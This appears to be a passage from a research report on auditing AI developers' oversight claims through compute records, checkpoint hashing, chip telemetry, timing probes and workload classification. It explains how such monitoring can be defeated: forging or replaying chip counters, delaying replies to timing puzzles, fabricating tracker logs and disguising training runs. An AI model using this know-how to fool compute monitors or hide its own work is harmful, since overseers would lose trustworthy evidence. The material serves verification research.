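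An auditor who can read the verdicts should therefore check how often the experts overruled the assistant. On the 280 hard sentences, the majority verdict of unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time and the AI's verdict 60.5%, so they must have differed on at least 10.8% of the sentences. If experts on similarly hard material almost never disagree with their assistant, the developer is paying them $100 an hour to approve its verdicts without checking them.

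### Reward models that write out their reasoning

The worked example assumes a reward model that reads an answer and outputs a number. Many newer ones, known as generative or reasoning reward models, first write an analysis of the answer, so scoring takes much more compute. They are about five times slower than conventional ones even in fairly controlled comparisons, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). The gap grows when they write hundreds or thousands of tokens before scoring each answer.

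*Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports how long several reward models took per judgment on two H100s. A conventional model with 7 billion parameters took 0.015 seconds, a reasoning model of the same size took 5.1 seconds, and the paper's own 14-billion-parameter model, which judges in two passes, took 15.9 seconds. Scoring 500,000 answers one at a time would take about 4 H100-hours with the conventional model and 1,400 with the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. In practice a developer would score many answers at once, which would reduce both figures.

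If the reward model in the worked example generated 20,000 tokens about each answer, scoring would rise from 1,400 to about 4,200 H100-hours at the same utilization rates. Training it would also take more compute, because developers often train such models with reinforcement learning. If it generated eight judgments of 2,000 tokens for each comparison and was then trained on all of them, with the two answers as context, training would take about 1,800 H100-hours instead of 84.

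None of this extra computing requires an expert. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes scoring with these models as "a full LLM inference workload", meaning that it needs the same kind of computing as running a chatbot. The experiments used language models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B to score answers to math problems, and no specialist judged any of the answers. The model in training could write up to 15,000 tokens per answer, and the reward model could write up to 20,000 tokens about it.

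Scoring can also take up most of a training run for reasons unrelated to careful oversight. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) trains a small model to suggest approaches to a problem. To score eight suggested approaches, the method has another model write 1,024 answers and a judge model check each one. Writing and checking the answers took about 94% of a typical 413-second training step, while the policy update took about 10 seconds. An auditor who treated heavy reward computation as a sign of careful oversight would be misled by a run like this.

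Experts can still contribute to a reasoning reward model, and their written critiques may be the best evidence that they did. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewards the model during training when its critiques make the same main points as critiques written by people. In tests on two small models, this worked better than rewarding correct verdicts alone. *EnGRICH* (2026) also extracts criteria from human critiques and applies them to comparisons that have only a verdict. A modest number of critiques could then shape training on a much larger collection of comparisons, and the finished reward model runs without human input. The auditor can at least read the critiques, ask the specialists whether they wrote them, and check that the critiques predate the reward model's training.

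## Collecting the records and judging who could have altered them

A prediction of 12,600 H100-hours is useful only if the auditor can compare it with a figure that the developer could not simply have typed in. Large training runs produce many records, but most come from the developer's own staff and software. The table below lists these records, starting with the most aggregated.

| Record | What it measures | How finely | Who produces it | Who could change it | What it bears on |
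|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity meters | Energy use of a site, hall or rack | Minutes to months | Utility, or site operator for inner meters | Utility or site operator | Whether computing took place |
| Cloud invoices and reservations | Type and number of chips, hours | Usually an hour or less | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Whether the chips were available |
| Scheduler logs | User, job name, machines, start and end | Each job, to the second | Cluster software | Cluster administrators; users pick the job names | Computing used, type of work |
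| Experiment trackers | Settings, rewards, answer lengths | Each training step | Developer's training code | Developer | Type of work, method |
| Checkpoints and transcripts | Saved weights; text of debates and verdicts | Weights at intervals, text in full | Developer's training code | Developer | Method, effect on the weights |
| Chip telemetry | Power, temperature, memory use, clock speed | About once a second | Chip and its driver software | Anyone with administrator rights on the host computer | Computing used, type of work |
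| Network traffic | Volume and timing of messages between machines, sometimes their contents | Seconds for totals, single messages for captures | Network switches | Whoever runs the network | Type of work; with contents, also method and effect on the weights |

### From the meter to the network

The utility's meter is the hardest of these records for a developer to change, because another company owns it and bills from it, but it is also the least detailed. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, puts the energy use of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, at about 3,600 kWh a day during training. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, or 0.15% of the load of a 100-megawatt data center. Even a much larger run could leave the meter's reading unchanged if its chips would otherwise have been busy with something else. Ansari considers power monitoring ready for coarse detection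 only, and notes that no published study measures how often other heavy computing is mistaken for AI training. Meters on single halls or racks give finer readings, but the building's operator usually owns them.

A cloud invoice is more specific, but it shows how much computing the customer had access to, not how much it used. A customer that reserves 1,000 chips for two months pays for them even if they sit idle, so the invoice gives only an upper limit on the computing the customer did with that provider.

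The job scheduler assigns chips to jobs, and its log is the first record that might separate the stages of training. If the developer trained its reward model as a separate job, the log should show when that job ran and on how many chips. However, many reinforcement learning systems run rollouts, scoring and updates inside a single job, which the log records as one line. Engineers can give a job any name, including "debate", so an auditor should give the logged hours some weight but the job names almost none.

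Experiment trackers are programs that store numbers from the training code as it runs, such as the average reward at each step. For a debate run, these numbers might include how often each side won and how long the speeches were, which an ordinary run would not normally produce. But a script could fabricate the whole history in an afternoon. Some developers use a tracker hosted by another company, and its records are somewhat better evidence because the host's servers keep their own upload times.

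Checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, are the most direct evidence of whether the claimed training changed the model. At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a 100-billion-parameter model takes up 200 gigabytes, and the extra data needed to resume training can multiply that several times. Because checkpoints are so large, developers tend to delete most of them, so the auditor and developer should agree before training starts on which to keep.

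Changing the date on a file is easy, but the developer can give the auditor a way to detect it. Whenever the developer saves a checkpoint, it sends the auditor a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. Changing a single weight would change the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. If the checkpoint later matches the hash, the auditor knows that this exact file existed by the day the hash arrived, though not how the developer made it. The developer can also hash debate transcripts, experts' critiques and scheduler logs. Hashing all these records daily would take very little effort and would prevent the developer from altering earlier records undetected after learning the auditor's prediction. The developer could still fabricate records as it went along, but that takes more planning.

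Network switches count the data that passes between machines. Policy updates usually require the chips to exchange a lot of data at every step, while rollouts require much less, so the totals can help identify the type of work. If someone also captures the contents of the messages, an auditor can use them as evidence when re-running part of the training.

### Renting and owning

When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider has its own reasons to record how long they are used. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) builds on this by proposing that cloud companies act as "record keepers" for AI regulation. They would also secure models against theft, verify what customers do, and cut off those who break the rules. Record keeping would be the least demanding of the four roles, because the companies already collect most of the data for billing, maintenance and fraud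 detection.

Heim and colleagues assessed whether a customer could falsify each of these types of data. They judged billing data, such as the hardware requested and the hours used, very hard or impossible to alter. Providers also monitor power and the traffic between machines, and some record how heavily each chip's cores and memory are working. A customer could distort those readings by changing how its software runs, though this would probably slow it down. Providers typically design their services so that they cannot see the code, data or training settings.

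The provider's evidence is therefore of little use for checking which training method the developer used. An invoice could confirm that the developer rented enough chips for half a million debates, but not that any model argued with another. The paper's feasibility ratings also cover less than its general argument. It rates measuring the computing in large pre-training and inference workloads as feasible, and recognizing such workloads as likely feasible. The ratings don't mention fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which the paper treats as a separate stage called "enhancement".

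Still, the invoice makes exaggeration hard. A developer that wants credit for chip-hours it never used has to persuade another company to falsify its accounts, or pay for the hours. Readings that the provider takes at the rack or the network switch don't pass through the developer's machines, so they can be used to check what the developer's software reports.

Many developers run their own data centers and so have no such invoice. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens their scheme, because the company being checked then keeps its own records. They suggest borrowing from the supervision of corporations that run their own banks, and mention whistleblower schemes and direct inspections by the regulator. They also insist that a technology company should not escape the rules by describing its computing as internal. The remaining outside sources of records are the utility, the chip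 seller and perhaps a landlord. Their records show how much computing the site could have done, which is very weak evidence about a run that used 1% of that capacity.

Many cases fall between renting and owning, since some cloud companies are major investors in the developers they supply. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that provider data may be less useful where the two companies are closely integrated. An auditor should check for ownership ties between them before treating the provider's invoice as independent evidence.

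Researchers have since analyzed the legal and engineering sides of the record-keeper idea, but it has not been used much in practice. Erben and colleagues considered having European regulators compare developers' reports with data from cloud companies. This seemed technically feasible to them but less feasible legally, because about 75% of data centers are outside Europe. They suggested a voluntary version in which developers ask their providers for the data and submit it as proof of compliance. That may suit an oversight claim better than a compulsory scheme would, because a developer that did the oversight work wants people to believe it, and one that refuses to request its own invoices would need to explain why.

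Ansari rates provider metadata and billing records as "currently deployable", the highest of four grades, but notes that each provider sees only its own customers and nobody sees privately owned clusters. Harack, Trager and colleagues are more cautious. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, they conclude that states could not verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They considered rival governments with military secrets and deliberately made pessimistic assumptions. Checking one company's claim about its own product should be easier, if the company cooperates.

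### Why the chip's own readings are weak evidence

AI chips already measure much of what an auditor would want to know. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and the data passing over its connections. An auditor who could trust the count of operations would not have to guess the utilization rate.

A developer could alter these counters' readings before they reach the auditor. Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and software reads them through the host, the ordinary computer that controls the chip. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, state that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress them. "Privileged" means having administrator-level control, which a developer has over its own machines and generally also over whole machines that it rents.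 Even the H100 has no sealed log that would preserve the original readings. A developer could record the telemetry of one genuine training run and replay it for another month, and the file would look normal because the readings came from a real run.

One possible remedy is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that is supposed to keep its contents safe from the host. Monfared and colleagues are skeptical. They list successful attacks on Intel's and AMD's versions and cite a cheap, practical attack on Nvidia's equivalent, Confidential Computing mode. Nvidia itself excludes advanced physical attacks from the mode's protections. Monfared and colleagues add that the mode provides some basic sealing of telemetry but no guaranteed accounting of how the chip's resources were used.

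Those objections matter most when the adversary is a government. A company is unlikely to open up thousands of servers and tamper with the memory connections to make its debate program look bigger, and it is even less likely that every technician would keep quiet about it. Ansari distinguishes commercial adversaries from national ones, and argues that the standard should be equipment that reveals tampering, as in nuclear inspection, rather than equipment that makes tampering impossible. By that standard, sealed readings would improve on a file that any administrator can edit.

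Better meters would require new hardware. Ansari describes one design that scatters thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Neither design has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough of the world's chips have the feature. The cheapest option is to adapt the existing counters, which Ansari considers reasonable for cooperative companies but weak against determined ones. Even a perfect meter would show only how many operations the chip performed, not what they were for.

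### Timing the chip from outside

Monfared and colleagues looked for measurements that work even when nobody can trust the host or the chip. An outside computer, the challenger, sends the chip a puzzle and times the reply. If the chip is busy with other work, the reply should take longer. They tested four kinds of puzzle:

- *A random search* that takes many guesses and a lot of memory. On a T4, an older and smaller Nvidia chip, replies slowed down when a language model was running at the same time, and a 7-billion-parameter model slowed them more than a 1-billion-parameter one.
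- *A chain of calculations* in which each step needs the result of the one before. Its timing varied much less than that of the random search, so a delay is easier to spot.
- *Large matrix multiplications*, which use the tensor cores, the parts of the chip that do most of the arithmetic in AI. On an H100, larger language models caused longer delays.
- *A memory test*, in which the challenger fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and later asks for a result that depends on reading it. If the data had moved to the host's memory, the reply took over 350 milliseconds longer. Running a 72-billion-parameter model pushed some of the data out, and the delay revealed it.

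In the overhead comparison, the first three puzzles ran continuously, drawing extra power and slowing the language models. The memory test ran at random moments and barely affected speed, but its data permanently occupied most of the chip's memory. Few developers would give up that much memory on a cluster training a large model.

Monfared and colleagues showed only that certain kinds of activity produced visible delays in a few experiments. They do not claim to prove what a chip computed. They give no rates of false alarms or missed detections, and they leave setting thresholds for each type of chip to future work.

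The puzzles have a more basic problem when used to check an oversight claim, because they suit cases where a chip owner wants its chips to look idle. A fast reply is hard to fake, since the hardware can only work so quickly, but anyone can produce a slow one by waiting. A developer that wants its chips to look busy with debates could leave them idle and delay every answer by the right amount. In the memory test, it could keep the challenger's data on the host.

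A fast reply to a probe could cast doubt on the developer's records, but a slow reply is almost no evidence either way. If the scheduler log shows a chip fully occupied with rollouts at 3 a.m., and the auditor gets a full-speed answer to a matrix puzzle sent to that chip at the same moment, either the log is wrong or another chip answered. Monfared and colleagues propose a test that identifies the model of chip from tiny rounding differences, but it cannot distinguish two chips of the same model. The probes could catch a careless developer this way, but only if the auditor set them up before training began.

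### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act requires some of these records. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose AI models have had to prepare technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. According to Erben and colleagues, the documentation must cover the computational resources used for training (such as the number of FLOP), the training time, the known or estimated energy consumption, and the design of the training process. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ FLOP.

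None of these entries requires a developer to report post-training compute separately, let alone split it by method. A developer could comply by reporting one total for the whole model. The description of the training process should at least mention debate if the developer used it, but that doesn't require the developer to record how many chip-hours debate took. The entry on computing also covers "other relevant details related to the training", which an official might interpret broadly enough to include a breakdown, and the Commission can request further information.

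A separate EU rule, which Heim and colleagues mention, requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy performance, beginning with figures for 2023. The reports include each site's energy consumption and data traffic. An auditor can compare them with the operator's own meter readings, but can learn little about any one training run from a site-wide total.

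Erben and colleagues devote a chapter to verifying training compute, mainly to catch developers who underreport it. Their most practical suggestion is to require two estimates, one from chip-hours, peak speed and utilization, and the other from the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per training token. They would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. They concede that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and that the comparison cannot detect fraud because both estimates rely on what the developer discloses.

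For debate, the rule of 6 also undercounts compute because, taken literally, it covers only the tokens that the model trains on. In the worked example, it would count the 6 × 10²¹ FLOP of policy updates but leave out the equal amount used in rollouts, so an honest developer's two estimates would differ by a factor of two even if no one made a mistake.

The study's proposed accounting rules would also leave most oversight work unrecorded. They cover computing that updates the final model's weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. This should include debates held during reinforcement learning. The rules exclude auxiliary models used to generate data and the production of reusable data, so the AI help for experts and the training of the reward model would probably not count.

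Developers could then skip detailed tracking of any techniques that together use less than 20% of the training compute, unless the authority specifically asked for them. The larger of the two debate runs in the earlier example used 1.2% as much compute as a frontier training run, so it would be exempt. Erben and colleagues give a far smaller example from a real model, Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. One stage of its post-training taught it to prefer better answers over worse ones and, by their count, took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for the original model. They acknowledge that such a small stage can still change a model's behavior in ways that matter for safety.

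They come closest to a split when they advise developers to keep cluster specifications for each phase of training, along with measured utilization rates. That would help by separating pre-training from post-training, but it would not separate debate from other reinforcement learning. This advice comes from outside experts, and the Commission has not adopted it as its position.

Other governments ask for less. The US reporting rules ended when Executive Order 14110 was revoked in January 2025, and Britain relies on voluntary agreements. Ansari reviewed all three governments' approaches in April 2026 and found that they depended on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical means of checking them. An auditor who wants chip-hours broken down by post-training method will need a contract that requires them, signed before the developer starts deleting checkpoints.

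## Reconciling chip-hours with the claimed work

Suppose the developer has signed such a contract, and the auditor has a ledger of the chip-hours booked to debate training. The auditor then has to work out whether the declared debates could have used all those hours, which is called compute accounting. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do it, all designed to expose hidden work. Each needs a list of declared work that the auditor has checked by other means, such as re-running samples.

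### Three ways to account for the computing

*Option A* counts hours. The auditor adds up the hours in which chips were active, then calculates how many of them the declared work explains:

hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × utilization)

The declared FLOP are the operations that the declared models and data require. The peak is the most operations a chip could perform in an hour at the numerical precision used. The auditor assumes a utilization near the best that similar work has achieved on similar chips, rather than measuring it.

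*Option B* counts operations and estimates them from electricity:

operations performed = ∫ P(t) × E(t) dt

P(t) is the chips' power draw in watts at time t, and E(t) is the number of operations they perform per joule of energy. (Baker and colleagues write "OP per Watt", but the units only work out with joules.) E varies with the type of work, the clock speed, the temperature and even the wear on the chip. The auditor compares the result with

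operations explained = declared FLOP × (HFU / MFU)

So far, "utilization" has meant model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of the chip's peak throughput used for operations the model needs. Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) is the share used for all operations the chip performs, including repeated ones.

*Option C* counts hours again, but an hour is explained only if the chip's physical signature fits:

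hours explained = chip-hours whose signature matches declared work

A signature is a pattern over time in power draw, data traffic or other outside measurements. The auditor could learn what pattern to expect by running the same kind of work on similar chips.

All three run into the same difficulty because nobody has a simple way to deduce how fast a chip is computing. Baker and colleagues put utilization at "below 1% to around 90%", depending on the work, the hardware and the software.

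### Operations needed and operations performed

HFU and MFU differ because chips often repeat work. In a policy update, the backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so many systems discard some and recompute them later. If the chip repeats the whole forward pass, it performs 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of the required 6, and HFU / MFU is 1.33. A perfect hardware counter would then record 8 × 10²¹ FLOP for the 6 × 10²¹ FLOP of updates in the debate example. *ThunderSync* (2026), which describes a faster reinforcement learning system, follows the usual convention of including recomputation in elapsed time but not in model FLOP.

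HFU can exceed MFU when a model generates text, because many systems now predict several tokens ahead, as RhymeRL does. It is therefore no longer safe to treat the two as equal by default, as Baker and colleagues do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model from the developer Reflection that uses a small helper model to make these predictions. The large model checks eight positions per pass and keeps about 4.4 tokens on average, so it performs about 1.8 times as many operations as the finished text needs.

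A developer can also leave real work out of its declaration by mistake. According to *Harnessing Routing Foresight for Micro-step-level MoE load balancing in RL Post-training* (2026), reinforcement learning systems typically run the finished rollouts through the model again before each update, to correct for differences between the generating software and the training software. *Jet-RL* (2026) says that a standard setup also includes a reference model and a critic model, each of which makes its own pass over the text. In the debate example, each extra pass by a model of the same size over the trained text would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 1,400 H100-hours at 40% utilization. An auditor who counts only rollouts, judging and updates would be unable to account for those hours in the ledger.

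### When the worry is overstatement

Suppose the ledger records 30,000 H100-hours, and the only declared work is the rollouts from the debate example, which the earlier formula put at 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Under option A at 40% utilization, the rollouts would account for 4,200 hours, and the developer would have to explain the other 25,800. But as with the compute cap discussed earlier, assumptions chosen to guard against hidden work can favor a developer that overstates its oversight.

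When a developer claims to have done *at least* a certain amount of debate, the auditor should make two calculations. One asks whether the hours could have held the work even if everything ran as fast as possible. The other asks how much work the hours would support if everything ran slowly. They need different assumptions:

| Assumption | Looking for hidden work | Trying to refute an overstated claim | Deciding how much to credit |
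|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization (A) | High | High | Low |
| Operations per joule (B) | High | High | Low |
| HFU / MFU (B) | Low | Low | High |
| Signature match (C) | Strict | Lenient | Strict |

For options A and B, an auditor can therefore reuse Baker and colleagues' cautious values to refute a claim, but using them to confirm one would be far too generous to the developer.

The refutation test also changes which honest developers risk being accused. Baker and colleagues worry that a company with slow software will be unable to explain all its hours, and they suggest offering it technical help. In the refutation test, slow software cannot lead to a false accusation because it only adds hours. The test will at first underestimate how much work a developer with unusually fast software can do per chip-hour, but the developer can correct this by demonstrating the speed.

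The ledger is worth checking early, because the arithmetic takes an afternoon and a failed check could save the auditor months of re-running samples. If the claim is about a share of all computing, the auditor needs the total anyway. Baker and colleagues would probably start elsewhere when a rule merely requires a company to run some workload, as a promise to train with debate does. They note that for such rules the verifier only has to check that the declared work is correct, without accounting for all the chips.

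### Two ledgers for the same debates

The table below shows what different ledgers would imply if the chips processed all 6 × 10²¹ FLOP of rollouts.

| H100-hours in the ledger | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 211% | 105% |
| 1,800 | 94% | 47% |
| 8,400 | 20% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 5.6% | 2.8% |

A ledger of 800 hours refutes the declaration outright, because no H100 can exceed its peak.

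At 1,800 hours, whether the claimed work is plausible depends on the numerical precision used. With 16-bit numbers, the chips would have needed 94% utilization, which is above Baker and colleagues' range for any type of work and not credible for generating text. With 8-bit numbers, they would have needed 47%, because the H100's peak speed is twice as high at that precision. *Jet-RL* uses 8-bit arithmetic for both rollouts and training, so an auditor shouldn't assume 16 bits just because it was once the norm.

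Published figures don't always make the precision clear. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, always calculates utilization from the 16-bit peak, so it would report 94% for an 8-bit run that used 47% of the chip's 8-bit peak. In a side calculation about storage costs, Baker and colleagues use 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for an H100, twice the 16-bit rate in the worked example. Nvidia also advertises that higher figure for 16-bit arithmetic, but only for matrices with half their entries zero in a set pattern. An auditor should therefore establish the precision and the peak before calculating utilization.

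Even 47% utilization would be hard to believe, because if the chips read 40,000 of each debate's 60,000 tokens at 60%, they would have to generate the other 20,000 at about 33%. But a key-value cache could be an innocent explanation. If it supplied half the tokens, the chips performed only 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and utilization falls to 23% of the 8-bit peak. So the 1,800-hour ledger refutes the declaration as written (60,000 tokens processed at 16 bits), but not the claim that 500,000 debates took place. The auditor should ask for evidence of each correction, such as configuration files that specify 8-bit arithmetic or server logs that count cached tokens. Otherwise the developer could keep adjusting its declaration until the numbers fit.

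A ledger of 30,000 hours would not show whether the debates used all of them. If they did, utilization was 5.6% at 16 bits, which is plausible because the chips could have read two thirds of the tokens at 40% and generated the rest at about 2%. It is just as plausible that the debates took 8,400 hours at 20%, and that the other 21,600 hours went to a failed experiment, another team's project or pointless work run to inflate the total.

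Chip-hours can refute a claim but cannot confirm it. The chip's maximum speed limits how much work a developer could have done in the recorded hours, so a claim that requires more work than that cannot be true. But utilization has no minimum, so a developer with more hours than the claimed work needs can always say that its software was slow.

### What utilization to expect

For training, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40% utilization, and Baker and colleagues say developers commonly achieve about 50%. Runs can fall well short of this. Reflection's pre-training of Beam ran at a steady 21% of the 16-bit peak, not counting recomputation. The updates in the debate example would take about 8,000 H100-hours at Beam's utilization, rather than 4,200 at 40%.

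Generation uses far less of the peak because memory limits it, and *EfficientRollout* (2026) gives a simple way to estimate how much less. The time for one step is roughly the larger of two quantities:

time = max(bytes moved / memory bandwidth, FLOP / computing rate)

In each step, the model generates one token for every debate in the batch. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, this means reading 200 gigabytes of weights from memory per step. An H100's memory delivers about 3.35 terabytes per second, so the read takes 60 milliseconds of one chip's time, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.2 milliseconds. (The model is too big for one H100, but splitting it across several doesn't change the ratio.) Generating one debate at a time therefore uses about 0.3% of the chip's peak arithmetic rate, and generating sixteen at a time uses about 5%. Keeping the arithmetic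 units fully busy would require nearly 300 debates at once. These estimates leave out the time spent fetching each debate's cached text.

Measurements on a single H100 in *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) roughly agree. Small models that handle both text and sound reached 0.1% to 0.3% utilization when they processed requests one after another, and about 3% to 10% with batching. A debate would use different models, but memory is the limit in both cases. A sensible starting range for debate training would be 20–50% for updates and 1–10% for generation, and any higher figure would need a demonstration. Reading can run about as fast as training, so average utilization for rollouts depends heavily on how much of each debate the models read rather than wrote.

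Developers also calculate "utilization" in several ways. According to *Planner-R1* (2025), the figure that the training system veRL logs covers only policy updates. *ThunderSync* divides the FLOP of the updates by the time for the whole step, including the wait for rollouts. Suppose the same chips spend 22% of a run on updates at 40% utilization and 72% on rollouts at 4%. The first method gives 40% and the second about 9%. Counting the rollouts' FLOP as well gives about 12%. A developer that applied the 40% figure to the 30,000-hour ledger could claim seven times as many rollout FLOP as the debates required.

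The "GPU utilization" shown by monitoring tools can also mislead, because it measures the share of time in which the chip was running anything at all. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, trained small models on six types of chip. On an AMD MI210 processing one text at a time, GPU utilization was 100%, while model FLOP utilization was 1.2%.

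### Why power readings don't settle it

Option B would avoid these arguments if auditors could infer the number of operations from electricity use, but Enskat and Wiesner's results suggest that they often can't. When Enskat and Wiesner increased the batch from one text to 128, model FLOP utilization rose by a factor of 36 to 72, depending on the chip, while power rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 2.0. An Nvidia A100 drew 189 watts at 0.4% utilization and 307 watts at 28%. An auditor who used the 28% run as a baseline and assumed that operations are proportional to power would overestimate the number of operations in the 0.4% run by a factor of about forty.

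A fitted line is more accurate than simple proportion. For each chip, Enskat and Wiesner could predict power from utilization with an average error of roughly 10%, or 1% if they also knew the precision and batch size. The auditor, though, has to infer utilization from power. On the A100, each percentage point of utilization added about 4.5 watts, so an 11% error on a reading of 250 watts corresponds to about six percentage points. That may be tolerable for an update running at 40% utilization, but it exceeds the total utilization of most text generation. Enskat and Wiesner tested only training, on single chips, and they expect generation to fit worse.

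Baker and colleagues suggest that a power reading might yield a "menu of options", with one number of operations if the chip was training and another if it was generating, and that the developer could then show results matching one of them. A developer that wants to overstate its work would pick the option with the most operations, so an auditor deciding how much work to credit should start from the one with the fewest.

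### Honest reasons for extra hours

Some mismatch is normal even if the developer declared everything correctly, partly because chips sit idle during rollouts. He et al. found that systems such as veRL leave more than 46% of their computing resources idle, which would nearly double the hours needed for the same work. *TIDE* (2026) reports a milder loss in systems where the same chips alternate between rollouts and updates. These systems reached 57–83% of the throughput possible with the chips fully used. In one setup, the waste came to 12.6% of the rollout hours and 8.4% of the whole run.

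Crashes also add chip-hours, because the developer has to go back to the last checkpoint and repeat the lost work, and the ledger includes the hours from both attempts. Beam's pre-training utilization fell from 21% to 18% once Reflection included the warm-up after restarts. The same loss would raise the 12,600 H100-hours predicted for debate training to 14,700. The auditor can check for this fairly easily, since the scheduler's log should show the restarts and the experiment tracker should show the repeated training steps.

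On a shared cluster, a job's speed also depends on which machines it gets. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that placing a job on random machines in a 512-chip cluster can slow it down by a factor of two or three because the network becomes congested. Two identical debate runs could therefore differ by thousands of chip-hours. Some clusters also serve customers during the day and run training at night. If the ledger records only which team reserved the machines, it may attribute chip-hours spent on customers' requests to debate.

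Finally, a project usually includes supporting work that developers don't think to declare, such as test runs and helper models. Reflection used about 3,400 chip-hours on Nvidia's newer B300s to train the small model that guesses tokens for Beam so that Beam can generate text faster. Those hours equal more than a quarter of the total predicted for the smaller debate run.

The auditor should ask for a record of each of these causes instead of accepting a general allowance for overhead. Idle time shows up in chip telemetry, and a helper model leaves its own checkpoints. If the developer can document 5,000 of the 21,600 surplus chip-hours, it still has 16,600 to explain.

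### Small claims inside large totals

These errors matter much more when the auditor has only a total for the whole cluster. Suppose a company runs 10,000 H100s for 60 days, or 14.4 million chip-hours. The smaller debate run would take 12,600 of them, or 0.09%. The version with 100 times as many debates would take 1.26 million, or about 9%.

To find either debate run by subtraction, the auditor would estimate the hours that all the other declared work needed, subtract them from the total, and check whether enough remained for the debates. If that estimate is off by 10%, the error is about 1.3 million hours, which is slightly more than the larger debate run and a hundred times the smaller one. The total would therefore still balance if the company had skipped the debates entirely. An error of 10% would be a good result, since restarts alone changed Beam's average utilization by about 14%.

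A company that ran the debates would have the same trouble proving it this way. Baker and colleagues' accounting works for its original purpose because a very large hidden training run would leave a gap too big for such errors to explain. To check a claim about a small amount of oversight work, the auditor needs hours for each job, with the debate jobs listed separately, so that a 10% error applies to 12,600 hours rather than 14.4 million.

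Listing jobs separately also lets the auditor check for double counting. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) study developers who split one large training run across several cloud accounts so that each piece stays below a reporting threshold. They propose linking jobs to customers and adding up the pieces. A developer that overstates its oversight may instead be tempted to count the same hours twice, for example once as debate training for a product and again towards a pledge on safety research. If every entry names the machines and gives start and end times, the auditor can sort the ledger by machine and look for hours that appear under both claims.

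## Identifying the type of work from telemetry and power

Of the 30,000 H100-hours in the ledger, 21,600 may or may not have been used for the declared debates. If an auditor knew what kind of work the chips did in those hours, they could at least rule out some explanations, such as that the chips sat idle or ran a physics simulation. Workload classification tries to identify the type of work from power draw, memory use and similar readings, without looking at code or data. Option C in Baker and colleagues' accounting depends on it.

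### Why training and generation look different

After the forward pass through the text, training runs two steps that text generation lacks. These are the backward pass and the optimizer update, which applies the resulting changes to the weights.

The forward and backward passes in training process thousands of tokens at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. During generation, those units are mostly idle while data loads from memory. *CTRL* (Yang, Li and Wen, 2026) reports this difference in a reinforcement learning system running on H100s, where the tensor cores were active 10% of the time during rollouts and 56% of the time during training.

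The chip's power dips briefly during the optimizer update because memory speed limits this step. For each weight, the chip fetches the current value, the proposed change and some running averages from earlier steps, does a little arithmetic, and writes the results back.

Training across many chips also makes power draw rise and fall in a regular cycle. Each chip processes part of the batch, then all the chips exchange results before the weights change, and they draw less power during the exchange. In a large run this cycle takes about a second, and because the chips are synchronized, it can be visible in the power draw of the whole building. Text generation usually has no such cycle across chips, because the serving software keeps adding and removing requests.

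Reading text is harder to distinguish from training than generating text is, because a model reading a long prompt processes many tokens at once, as it does in training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, looked at 286 setups on an H100 that involved no training. In 101 of them (35%), the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range typical of training. Reading prompts at one common precision matched training almost exactly, while generating text did not. A classifier therefore also has to use changes in the readings over time.

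Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to be the hardest signal to disguise, because training on a token takes about three times as much energy as just processing it. But the auditor doesn't know how many tokens the chip processed, and processing three times as many without training would use about the same amount of energy.

### Classifying work from the chip's own readings

In April 2026, Ansari cited a classifier that identified AI training with 95% accuracy among cooperative users, but found no systematic test of such classifiers against people trying to fool them. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test two months later.

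The dataset contains 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop part to the B200. Each run's record has nine readings, taken about once a second: how busy the chip was, how busy its memory was, the amount of memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent to and received from the host computer. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference (the use of a finished model), and 185 were other work, such as video rendering, cryptocurrency mining or sitting idle. Nearly half of the training runs were disguised as something else.

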